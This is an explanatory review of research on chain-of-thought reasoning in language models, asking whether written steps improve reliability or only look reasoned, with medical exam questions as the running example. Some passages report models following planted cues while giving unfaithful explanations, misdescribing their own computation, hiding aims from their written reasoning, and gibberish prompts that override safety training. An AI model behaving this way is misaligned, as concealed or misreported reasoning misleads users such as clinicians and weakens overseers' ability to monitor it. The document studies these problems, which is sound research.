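# Does chain-of-thought make language models more reliable, or only look more reasoned? Evidence on shortcuts, unfaithful steps and medical questions

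## What a chain of thought is and what it could be good for

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Asked whether a patient can take a certain drug, a model might first list the patient's other medicines, then note which interact with that drug, and then answer yes or no. Researchers usually compare this with direct answering, where the same model gives only the answer.

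People hope these steps will lead to a better answer and give an explanation that a reader can check. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) argue that stated reasons would help clinicians sort out disagreements between a machine's suggestion and an expert's. Either hope can be met without the other, since the steps might improve an answer while giving a false picture of how the model reached it, or accurately describe a bad way of answering.

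### Why writing things down can help

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from all the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each new token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers of computation, however hard the question is. A model that has to reply with a single letter must therefore do all its work in one pass. If it writes steps first, each step becomes part of the text it computes later tokens from, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as a person uses scrap paper.

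Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0, so the answer is 21. If the model writes out these steps, each takes one easy division, using numbers already on the page. Otherwise, it would have to do all three divisions before writing its first token.

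The comparison with scrap paper only goes so far, because the text is not the model's only memory. For each new token the model also draws on internal values that it computed at earlier points in the text, and no reader sees those. So a model can work something out without writing it down. It can also write something down and then make no use of it. A little notation makes this precise. Call the question *q*, the written steps *s* and the answer *a*. The probability that the model ends on a given answer is then

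$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_s P(s \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, s)$$

where the sum runs over all the steps that the model might write. The last factor is the one to watch. If it changes a lot from one set of steps to another, the steps help to decide the answer. If it hardly changes, the question alone has settled the answer and the steps are, as far as the answer goes, decoration.

### Prompting a model to write steps, and training it to

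There are two ways to get a chain of thought from a model. The first is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks for one. The prompt may include a few worked examples with their steps written out, or just an instruction such as "think step by step". Prompting does not change the model itself.

Developers train a reasoning model to write long intermediate steps without being asked. Sim and Chen give OpenAI's o1 series, which first appeared in September 2024, as an example. They say training often begins with fine-tuning on worked solutions and then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and an algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

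In the version of this training that Sim and Chen describe, people compare pairs of outputs, and the score comes from a second network that learns to predict which one they will prefer. In outcome-based training, which Anthropic used on maths and coding problems in a study of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, the score depends on whether the final answer is right. Neither score measures whether the steps truthfully show how the model reached its answer. Scores based on people's preferences might even favour steps that merely read well, if the people comparing outputs can see them.

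Reasoning models have also made direct answering harder to study. *Reasoning*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists several recent models whose reasoning users cannot switch off, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Researchers can vary how much these models reason, but cannot test them without any reasoning. GPT-5.6, by contrast, may write no reasoning steps on an easy prompt, even at a high effort setting, so researchers who ask for reasoning cannot assume they got any.

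### What the user gets to see

The trace is the full text of a reasoning model's intermediate steps. The response is the text that follows it, addressed to the user, and it often includes a short explanation of its own. The distinction matters mainly because users of most of the leading commercial models can read the response but not the full trace.

Anthropic never returns the raw trace of a current Claude model. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest models. On several of these, a request to repeat the reasoning in the response may end in a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5, OpenAI also hides the raw trace but gives a summary to developers who ask for it. The hidden trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*,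 the company sends only the final output unless a developer turns on summaries. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the guide to the Grok models, describes encrypted traces, with readable summaries for Grok 4.7.

Not every developer does this. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, writes a visible trace between two markers, so software can extract it.

A doctor who consults one of the hidden-trace models therefore reads a summary, the explanation in the response, or both. Another model writes the summary and could distort even a truthful trace. Outside researchers who want complete traces have to work largely with open models such as R1, and their findings may not hold for commercial models.

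### Shortcuts, faithfulness and plausibility

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on familiar test items for the wrong reason and fails when the items change. "Pick the longest option" is a shortcut if an exam's writers tended to word the correct option most carefully. Linking a stock phrase to a diagnosis without considering the rest of the case is also a shortcut. Doctors recognise patterns too, often rightly, but this fails when the pattern leaves out a fact that should change the answer. An answering method is robust if it still works when the items change in such ways. Accuracy on the original items does not measure robustness.

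The standard terms for assessing explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which predates chain-of-thought prompting. The paper separated two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it has legal consequences.

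They also show why an explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a tool could highlight random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Similarly, if a trial found that doctors make better decisions after reading a model's reasoning, that would show that the reasoning is useful, but not whether it is faithful.

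Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who rate an explanation are rating how plausible it is. They also conclude that the tests should not use the correct answers, since a faithful account of a wrong answer is still faithful. They reject the assumption that some methods are faithful by design, which they say should be tested like any other claim. The same applies to chains of thought, which can look like a direct view of the model's reasoning because they come before the answer.

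Anthropic compares the problem to a student who, before an exam, gets a note with the answer to one question. The student's explanation is faithful if it says that the note influenced the choice, but not if it leaves the note out, even if it gives a page of excellent reasoning for the same answer.

### One question, four cases

The following exam question is invented.

> A 34-year-old man has had a slowly growing, ring-shaped rash on his thigh for five days. Two weeks ago he hiked through woods in Connecticut. He once had an anaphylactic reaction to amoxicillin. He has taken doxycycline without trouble. Which drug is the best choice? (A) amoxicillin (B) doxycycline (C) ciprofloxacin (D) prednisone

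The rash points to early Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Amoxicillin and doxycycline both treat it, but the patient's allergy rules out amoxicillin, so the answer is B. A model could also reach B through the shortcut "ring-shaped rash after a hike, so doxycycline", which ignores the allergy. An examiner can test for this by changing the patient's history so that the dangerous reaction was to doxycycline instead of amoxicillin. The right answer is then A, but a model using the shortcut would still answer B.

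Suppose also that a model's trace on the original question is one of two texts. The allergy text reads, "This is early Lyme disease. Amoxicillin would work, but the anaphylaxis rules it out, so doxycycline." The rule text reads, "A ring-shaped rash after a hike means doxycycline. The allergy makes no difference." Either text can occur with either way of answering, so there are four cases.

| What the answer rests on | Trace | Original question | Drugs swapped | Is the trace faithful? |
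|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts | Allergy text | Right | Right | Yes |
| Clinical facts | Rule text | Right | Right | No |
| Shortcut | Rule text | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| Shortcut | Allergy text | Right | Wrong | No |

All four models score the same on the original question, so accuracy does not distinguish them. Swapping the drugs separates the models that used the clinical facts from those that used the shortcut, but it does not show which traces were truthful. Reading the traces alone does not show this either, because each text appears once as a true account and once as a false one. Identifying the false accounts requires comparing each trace with the result of the swap.

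For a clinician, the dangerous combination is the shortcut with the allergy text. The answer is right and the argument is medically sound, but the next patient, who has the other allergy, gets the wrong drug. *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a 2023 work on models that handle images and text, quotes a relevant warning by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu and distinguishes a faithful explanation from a correct argument for the answer, which does not depend on how any model decided. The shortcut with the rule text is much safer, because a reader who sees "the allergy makes no difference" will stop and check.

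Real models are less clear-cut than this. An answer may depend partly on the rash and partly on the allergy, and the swap might change the answer to sixty out of a hundred such questions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and on which tasks, instead of declaring it faithful or not.

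### The medical exams

Most of the medical evidence comes from four sets of questions. MedQA has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its English four-option version has 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). MedMCQA has more than 190,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams in 21 subjects, according to *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). PubMedQA has research questions that a model answers with yes, no or maybe, usually using the abstract of a study. The medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, covers anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional medicine, human genetics, college medicine and college biology.

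A sample question in Vals AI's *MedQA*, a public ranking of models, shows why MedQA questions seem suited to reasoning in written steps. A woman has chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease of a chloride transporter, and the model must pick a likely complication of a vitamin deficiency. The disease is cystic fibrosis, which impairs the absorption of fat and therefore of vitamin K. Blood clots slowly without vitamin K, so the correct option is a prolonged clotting time. None of these links is in the question. But a model that has seen many such questions may go straight from "chloride transporter" to the clotting test.

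Leading models now answer nearly all MedQA questions correctly. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, reported 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM, a record at the time. By April 2026 the top three models in the Vals AI ranking were o1 with 96.52%, GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. Vals AI tests models on both plain questions and versions with racial stereotypes inserted, but doesn't explain how the two count toward the headline score, so its scores are not strictly comparable with others. Still, *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of fourteen models from November, reported a similar best score of 94.7%. Scores on the other exams have risen less. In the same comparison, the best PubMedQA score was 81.6%, barely above the 81.2% that GPT-4 reached in 2023, and the best model on MedMCQA still scored below human experts.

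Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models because the scores are clustered near the top. A model that scores 95% misses about 64 of the 1,273 test questions, so better reasoning could add at most 64 correct answers. The questions have also been public since 2020, so models may have been trained on them and may be recalling the answers, which is also a shortcut.

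## Four views of what the written steps are worth

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that language models often answer better when they write steps first, but people disagree about why, and about how much a reader can learn from the steps. Most of the arguments fall into four positions, some of which are compatible.

### The steps improve answers and expose errors

If a model writes out the reasoning behind its answer, a doctor can check the facts and the logic before deciding how far to trust the diagnosis. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) described this hope in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* and tested part of it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

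The study used MedQA questions that ask for a diagnosis, with the answer options removed so that the models had to name the disease themselves. GPT-3.5 answered 518 of these questions and GPT-4 answered 498. One prompt asked for ordinary step-by-step deduction. Four others imitated ways clinicians reason: listing possible diagnoses and narrowing them down, matching symptoms to diseases, working from the physiology, and updating probabilities. Every prompt included the same two example cases, worked through in that prompt's style. In one, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless and confused after hip surgery and has small spots of bleeding in her skin. The probability version starts with a 0.05% chance of a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone blocks blood vessels. The spots raise the chance to 5%, the confusion to 10% and the recent surgery to 60%.

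GPT-3.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly with the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and 31% with direct answering. The direct prompt had no worked examples, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 answered 76% correctly with the ordinary prompt and between 72% and 78% with the clinical styles, differences small enough to be due to chance.

Reasoning like a clinician did not make GPT-4 more accurate. The case for reading its steps is that they contained false logic more often when the answer was wrong. Savage and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-4's rationales and found false logic in 65% of those that led to wrong answers, compared with 18% of those that led to right ones.

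Suppose those rates hold in general, and 78 of every 100 answers are right. About 14 of the right answers and 14 of the 22 wrong ones would then have a flawed rationale, so a doctor who found a flaw would be looking at a wrong answer about half the time. If the doctor set those 28 answers aside, about 8 of the remaining 72 would be wrong, an error rate of 11% instead of 22%. This assumes that the doctor spots every flaw.

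Savage and colleagues warn that a sound rationale does not guarantee a right answer. They also suggest that GPT-4 might have chosen a diagnosis first and then written a rationale in the style the prompt asked for. That would explain why the style made so little difference, although GPT-4 may instead have reached the best score that the case descriptions allowed. Their hope could still be right in either case, as long as bad rationales and wrong answers tend to occur together.

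### The steps persuade but leave out the real cause

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think this kind of trust is dangerous. They argue that a chain of thought does not explain the answer unless someone has checked it against what the model did. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation.

*Causal relevance* means that each step affects the answer. If replacing a statement with its opposite leaves the answer the same, the statement was irrelevant. In the Lyme disease example, one step in the trace was that the patient's anaphylaxis ruled out amoxicillin. If that step was causally relevant, changing it to "does not rule out" should at least make doxycycline a less certain choice.

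*Causal dependence* means that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model working out the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The prompt includes a false note that the sides add up to 32. The model does the geometry correctly, copies 32 into its last line and never mentions the note.

*Completeness* means that the steps disclose every critical cause of the answer. A simplified account can be complete even if it leaves out some internal calculations.

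*Soundness* means the steps follow the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the rules of a legal system. It fits badly with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues say it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg's point about wrong answers seems right here, because the trace that dismissed the allergy was bad medicine but could still be faithful. The rest of the argument does not depend on soundness.

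Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted a cue in the question and the model followed it without mentioning it in the written steps. They also describe silent corrections. A model might write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. A reader following the written steps would get the wrong answer, so the model must have done some of the reasoning outside them.

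Another of their examples is weaker. Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined something like a lookup table with a rough estimate of the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. But it gave this explanation after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. The example shows that models can misdescribe their own arithmetic, which is a reason to be suspicious of their written steps but not direct evidence about them.

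Barez and colleagues think the problem may lie in how these models are built. A language model processes many things in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes at once. Written steps come one after another, so they describe at most one of those routes. Barez and colleagues concede that the evidence for this comes mainly from small models.

They also consider the reply that a good argument for a correct diagnosis is useful wherever it came from. Suppose a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then justifies it from textbook knowledge. The justification would help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it would also hide the copying, so the doctor would have no warning of the cases where copying fails.

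### How many papers rely on the steps

To find out how much research relies on chains of thought, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers, dated between April 30, 2024 and June 5, 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each paper on a five-level scale, based on excerpts. The bottom level was for papers that made no claim about interpretability. The top two were for papers with a method, or a claim about safety or deployment, that would fail if the steps did not accurately describe what the model did.

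GPT-4o put 217 papers in the top two levels, 186 for relying on the steps in their methods and 31 for relying on them for safety or deployment. It classified another 152 as showing the steps to people as explanations but not otherwise relying on them.

That total is probably too high. In one check, a person classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had put 10 papers in the top two levels that the person did not. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o had put about 22 there, so the person disagreed with nearly half. Most of the 10 used the steps inside a method, for instance to score a model during training, without claiming that the steps explained anything. Counting any papers that GPT-4o wrongly left out would raise the total again.

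By the same strict test, GPT-4o placed 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%) in the top two levels, meaning it judged that a central claim in each depended on the steps being true. Its instructions may have raised this share, because one criterion for the top level was a claim that visible reasoning makes a system trustworthy enough for a high-stakes field, and medicine was listed as such a field. With only 35 papers, sampling error alone also gives a range of roughly 26% to 56%.

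Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) published a first version of the paper in July, under the same title. It covered the same period but used a looser test, counting papers that called chain of thought interpretable and built their system on it. Of 1,000 papers, 244 met this test, including 16 of 42 medical papers. The medical share hardly changed between versions, but the share for self-driving and robotics papers fell from 63% to 38%, so comparisons between fields depend heavily on the choice of test. Both versions describe the literature up to mid-2025 and may not describe current practice.

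### The steps are incomplete but informative

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, thinks that researchers have drawn too much from findings like these. In Nostalgebraist's *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the complaint is partly about what the experiments measure. To know whether the steps reflect how a model reached its answer, researchers would have to know how it did so, and mostly they don't. Many of them test something easier, which is whether the answer depends on the steps alone. In the notation used earlier, they ask whether

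$$P(a \mid q, s) = P(a \mid s)$$

so that the question *q* has no further influence once the steps *s* are on the page.

A model can fail this test even if its steps give a true account of how it reached the answer. With an easy question, it may have the answer as soon as it has processed the text. The steps and the answer then both come from that earlier computation, so changing the steps may not change the answer. A model could also pass the test with a false account, if the steps contained a hidden message that determined the answer while appearing to give other reasons for it.

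The essay illustrates the first case with a thought experiment. Someone asks you which language most people speak in Paris. A machine takes control of your voice, makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets you finish the sentence. If you say "French", you contradict what the machine made you say, and the experimenter calls you unfaithful. Researchers who edit a model's steps and find that it still gives the right answer may be running much the same experiment.

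This is a good objection to experiments that edit the steps, but it does not apply to those that plant a cue in the question, because there the model writes its own argument for the answer the cue suggested. Nostalgebraist later called the essay's account of one such experiment confused, but stood by the conclusion. For these cases, the remaining argument is that people also leave out much of what influenced them when they explain a decision. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, likewise distinguish an incomplete account from an unfaithful one.

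The essay also makes a positive argument for written steps on hard problems. One pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of calculations that each depend on the one before. The internal values kept from earlier text don't remove this limit, because the model can use them only in layers above those that produced them. Any longer chain of dependent calculations must therefore pass through the written text, which is usually in a language people can read. Writing a row of dots instead of words doesn't normally bring the same benefit. Models can learn to use dots only with special training, and the dots carry no intermediate results.

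Nostalgebraist concedes that the text could still mislead, especially if training punishes a model for revealing its reasoning, but advises reading it anyway and treating it like other imperfect tools for studying models. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) takes a similar view of monitoring, which depends on whether the steps contain enough information for developers to catch bad behaviour.

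Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need its written steps to solve hard tasks, but they reject the comparison with people, who also leave things out of their explanations. They give three reasons. People in critical professions face checks against documents and licences, whereas users often rely on a model's steps alone. Training can teach a model to keep its aims out of the text. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal values, which they could not do to a person without consent. The first reason seems the strongest for medicine, because hospitals do not rely on a surgeon's account alone, so surgeons' omissions do not justify relying on a model's account alone.

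### The extra text helps without being reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, go further than Barez and colleagues. They agree that the written steps improve answers, but see no good reason to think the improvement comes from what the steps mean to a human reader.

Their argument starts from outcome-based training, which DeepSeek used for R1. This training rewards a right answer regardless of what the trace contains, so it doesn't favour a valid argument over any other text that happens to precede right answers. The traces may look like human scratch work, including the "hmm" and "aha", simply because the models learned from human writing.

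They propose, as a speculation, that the trace works like an addition to the prompt. For a task *T* there may be some extra text *PA* such that

$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

and training teaches the model to produce such text for itself. The text does not have to make sense. People have found strings of gibberish that, added to a prompt, get a model to ignore its safety training, so meaningless text can certainly change what a model does.

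Some of their evidence comes from models they trained on mazes, each paired with a record of how a standard search algorithm had solved it. This let them check the models' own traces against the algorithm. The validity of a trace was only loosely related to whether the answer was right, and scrambling the traces in the training data did surprisingly little harm. Trace length was also a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Given an open space with no walls, where the solution is trivial, a model trained on complex mazes often wrote a very long trace and failed.

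Researchers trained small language models on worked answers to ordinary questions. R1's long, meandering traces improved the models' accuracy the most, but people rated those traces the least interpretable. A text that works well for training a model may therefore be hard for a doctor to follow.

The simplest version of this position is that any extra text helps. If that were true, dots should help as much as words, and they normally don't. Kambhampati and colleagues can answer that the particular words matter to the model, but not for the reasons a reader would suppose, which is harder to rule out. However, small models trained on mazes may not be a good guide to large models that have learned from a vast amount of human argument, where the ordinary meaning of a sentence helps predict the next one.

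Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that users cannot count on traces to mean what they appear to mean. They advise checking the answer and ignoring the trace. This works well for a maze or a computer program, but a doctor with a sick patient often has no quick way to check a diagnosis, which is why the reasoning looked attractive.

### Which views can be true together

Savage et al. and Barez et al. could both be right. Flawed rationales might be a useful warning of wrong answers even if they leave out the real causes of those answers. A doctor could then use the rationales to decide which answers to double-check, but not to find out why the model gave those answers.

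Barez and colleagues are also closer to Nostalgebraist than their titles suggest. Both expect the steps to leave things out, and neither would accept them without checking. They differ mainly on how to treat steps that nobody has checked yet. Nostalgebraist would read them in good faith, while Barez and colleagues would not call them an explanation, although they support using them for communication and monitoring. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to rely on the steps even for monitoring, at least where safety is critical.

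The view of Kambhampati and colleagues conflicts more sharply with two of the others. If a trace's validity has little to do with whether the answer is right, the checking that Savage and colleagues describe will not work. And if the meaning of the text is incidental, reading it does not show how a model solves a hard problem, as Nostalgebraist thinks it does.

### A dispute about a word

Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" should mean, which no experiment can settle. Suppose a model solves the Lyme disease question on clinical grounds as soon as it has processed the question, then writes a correct account of those grounds. The account is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. But editing it would not change the answer, so it fails both the test that Nostalgebraist criticises and Barez and colleagues' condition of causal relevance.

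Completeness raises a similar problem. Everyone accepts that an explanation can leave something out, so the dispute is over which omissions matter. A cue that changed the answer would seem to matter by any reasonable standard, at least to a doctor deciding whether to rely on the answer. But two people can agree on what happened and still differ over whether to call leaving out the cue "unfaithful" or "incomplete".

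### Five questions of fact

Experiments can help with the rest.

1. Do written steps keep a model from relying on shortcuts? The hope that they make answers more reliable depends on this. Kambhampati and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect it, since training rewards whatever text leads to right answers on the training problems.
2. Do the steps make medical answers more accurate, and do high exam scores survive when the shortcuts are gone? GPT-3.5's rise from 31% to 46% is encouraging, but it comes from an old model and an uneven comparison.
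3. Does the answer depend on what the steps say? Nostalgebraist would expect it to on hard questions and not on easy ones. Kambhampati and colleagues would expect the text to matter more than its meaning.
4. When something else sways the answer, how often do the steps mention it? This matters most when the influence is a misleading cue in a medical question.
5. Can readers use the steps to catch wrong medical answers? Savage and colleagues hope so, whereas Kambhampati and colleagues expect the steps to increase trust in right and wrong answers alike.

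## Whether written steps prevent shortcut answers

In the Lyme disease question, the shortcut answer doesn't account for the patient's allergy. A model that writes steps first may mention the allergy and then take it into account in its answer. People do something similar when they distrust a first impression and work the problem out on paper. So there is decent reason to expect written steps to protect against shortcuts, at least when a few lines of working would contradict the shortcut answer.

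But the model might also write the shortcut as its first step and continue from there. To find out which happens, researchers need to ask questions on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer, both with and without written steps.

### Trick questions from psychology

Psychologists already had a test made of such questions, the cognitive reflection test, which consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. If a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when is the cave half full? Many people say day 30, but the right answer is day 59, because the colony doubles on the last day.

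In 2023, researchers wrote 150 new problems of this kind and gave them to ten OpenAI models. The strongest model from before ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3, gave the tempting answer 80% of the time and the right one 5% of the time. People did better, giving the tempting answer 55% of the time and the right one 38%. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each question, GPT-3 wrote out steps every time. Its tempting answers fell to 29%, but its right answers rose only to 28%. Other mistakes became more common because the model often set up its algebra badly.

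The next models scored almost as well without written steps. When the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation, GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 88%, and GPT-3.5's did not change measurably.

A high score without steps could come from a sound method or from a better shortcut. GPT-3 was able to pick up a shortcut quickly. On the doubling problems, where subtracting one from the number of days gives the answer, its score rose from 12% to 92% after it saw seven solved examples.

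In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) changed the problems so that a shortcut answer would no longer work. In one version, a virus triples every day instead of doubling, and the question asks when it had infected 1/27 of a city instead of half. Every prompt ended with "Please think step by step." Five models, including GPT-4, averaged 86.8% on the original problems, 68.5% when two of the numbers changed and 53.1% when all three did. The changed problems may be harder, which could explain some of the drop, since getting from the whole city back to 1/27 takes three steps instead of one. However, more than nine in ten of the errors came from a wrong method rather than bad arithmetic alone.

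A second set of problems kept almost the same wording but had the virus infect a fixed number of new people each day, which makes the problem easier. Average accuracy fell to 12.5%. The models wrote out their steps as asked, but most answers still treated the growth as exponential, as in the problem they had seen before.

Ma and colleagues repeated both experiments with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Changing the numbers in the problems did not significantly affect its accuracy, but it averaged only 10.0% on the problems with changed mathematics. Most of its errors there came from solving the original problem instead of the changed one.

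The experiment did not include a prompt for a direct answer, so it shows that written steps were not enough to prevent shortcuts, but not whether they helped. The comparison with people is also limited, because it used five researchers from the same laboratory, who each answered a fifth of the problems.

### Six shortcuts, with and without steps

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison with a set of tests called Shortcut Suite. The main task is to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not imply "The senators contacted the artists", but it contains those words in that order. A model that looks for matching strings of words will wrongly label the pair "entailment".

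Three of the six question sets use overlapping words in this way. In each, "entailment" is the right answer to half of the 3,000 questions. The other three sets start from ordinary questions and make a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding "and green is not red" to the second sentence.

Yuan and colleagues tested eight models, from small open ones to GPT-4. The models answered directly or wrote out steps, in each case with either three examples or none. The researchers conclude that writing steps notably reduces reliance on shortcuts.

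The paper's own numbers support this less well than they seem to. It reports accuracy separately for the two halves of each overlap set, and a model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other. LLaMA2-13B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, came close to doing that on the set with strings of matching words. Answering directly and without examples, it scored 99.7% on the entailment half and 6.0% on the other. With steps, it scored 52.5% and 56.8%. The second half rose by about 50 points, but the first fell by about 47, so the average only went from 52.9% to 54.7%. The steps removed a strong bias towards "entailment" but left the model close to guessing, which would score 50%.

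Written steps helped GPT-4 on one set of questions but not on another. In the first set, the trap is a complete clause, as when "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" seems to imply that the student waited. Steps raised GPT-4's score on the trap half of this set from 80.0% to 94.0% and barely changed its score on the other half (96.7% before, 96.0% after), as we would expect if steps prevented shortcut answers. On the set with matching strings, steps made GPT-4 more likely to take the shortcut, as its score fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on the trap half and rose from 95.8% to 98.0% on the entailment half.

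Averaging the two halves, and then all eight models, gives the following accuracy for the conditions without examples.

| Question set | What the questions contain | Direct answering (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No added trap | 57.8 | 62.7 |
| Lexical overlap | The same words in a new arrangement | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| Subsequence | An unbroken string of words from the first sentence | 62.7 | 61.7 |
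| Constituent | A complete clause from the first sentence | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| Negation | An irrelevant phrase with a word such as "not" | 45.4 | 51.3 |
| Position | An irrelevant phrase, repeated five times | 48.8 | 54.1 |
| Style | A first sentence in Biblical English | 50.8 | 55.1 |

Written steps changed the averages on the three overlap sets by no more than about two points. They raised scores on the last three sets by four to six points, but they also raised scores on the standard questions by five. The gap between standard questions and those with an irrelevant negation was 12 points without steps and 11 with them. So the steps made these models somewhat better at the task overall but not much more resistant to the traps.

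The averages don't show how much the models differed. Three ordinary examples without steps led LLaMA2-70B to answer "entailment" almost every time. On the lexical overlap set, examples with steps raised its average from 51.8% to 72.2% but lowered that of Google's Gemini-Pro from 94.1% to 75.3%.

The steps behind the wrong answers also contained errors. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro justified the shortcut by writing that a second sentence, in which the professor did the recommending, was "syntactically identical" to the first. Errors in other traces included misreading a clause and getting stuck on the irrelevant phrase. A careful reader could catch errors like these.

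Contradictions between written steps are hard to detect automatically. Yuan and colleagues used another model to check each reasoning trace for them. GPT-4 answered every trap question in the lexical overlap set correctly, yet the checker rated only 11.3% of its traces as consistent. The checker probably marked a trace as contradictory when it correctly pointed out that the two sentences in the question disagreed.

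### What steps are good for

Much of this would make sense if steps mainly helped with calculation. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering from 110 papers. Steps added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

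The paper's own tests, which covered 14 models and 20 sets of questions, gave a similar result. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, up to 95% of the accuracy gain from chain-of-thought came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

To see why, Sprague and colleagues had a model first turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short computer program. The model then either gave the answer straight from the plan or worked through the plan in steps. Most of the improvement came from working through the steps, and little came from having the plan. Running the plan on a computer usually worked better still. Written steps are therefore a fairly good way for a model to keep track of a calculation, but a question about an allergy involves little calculation.

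However, these averages do not measure shortcuts directly. Suppose one question in twenty contains a trap, and steps double a model's accuracy on those questions from 40% to 80%. Its total score would rise by only two points. A small average gain could therefore be consistent with a large gain in robustness, although the results on Shortcut Suite, which consists largely of traps, don't suggest such a gain.

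Written steps can even push a model towards a shortcut. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models six tasks that people do worse on when they think in words. In one task, the model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. One feature matched the label 80% of the time, and the licence plate was unique to each vehicle. The model guessed every label, was told which guesses were right, and repeated the list until it made no mistakes or had tried 15 times.

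GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote steps. In the second case, it stalled at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, which is what following the 80% rule would achieve. It seems to have kept reasoning about the rule even though the right answers were already in the conversation. When the researchers told the model to match licence plates, the disadvantage disappeared.

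It is debatable whether relying on the rule counts as bad reasoning. The rule would probably give the right answer for an eleventh vehicle, where memorised licence plates would not help. But the task was to learn all ten vehicles, including the exceptions, and medicine has many rules with exceptions.

The paper is better known for a 36.3-point drop in accuracy. In that experiment, models saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. The drop is the difference between GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and o1-preview (57.7%), so it mixes the effect of the steps with the difference between two models. On the full set of questions, GPT-4o alone scored 87.5% without steps and 64.4% with them, a drop of 23.1 points, which is still very large.

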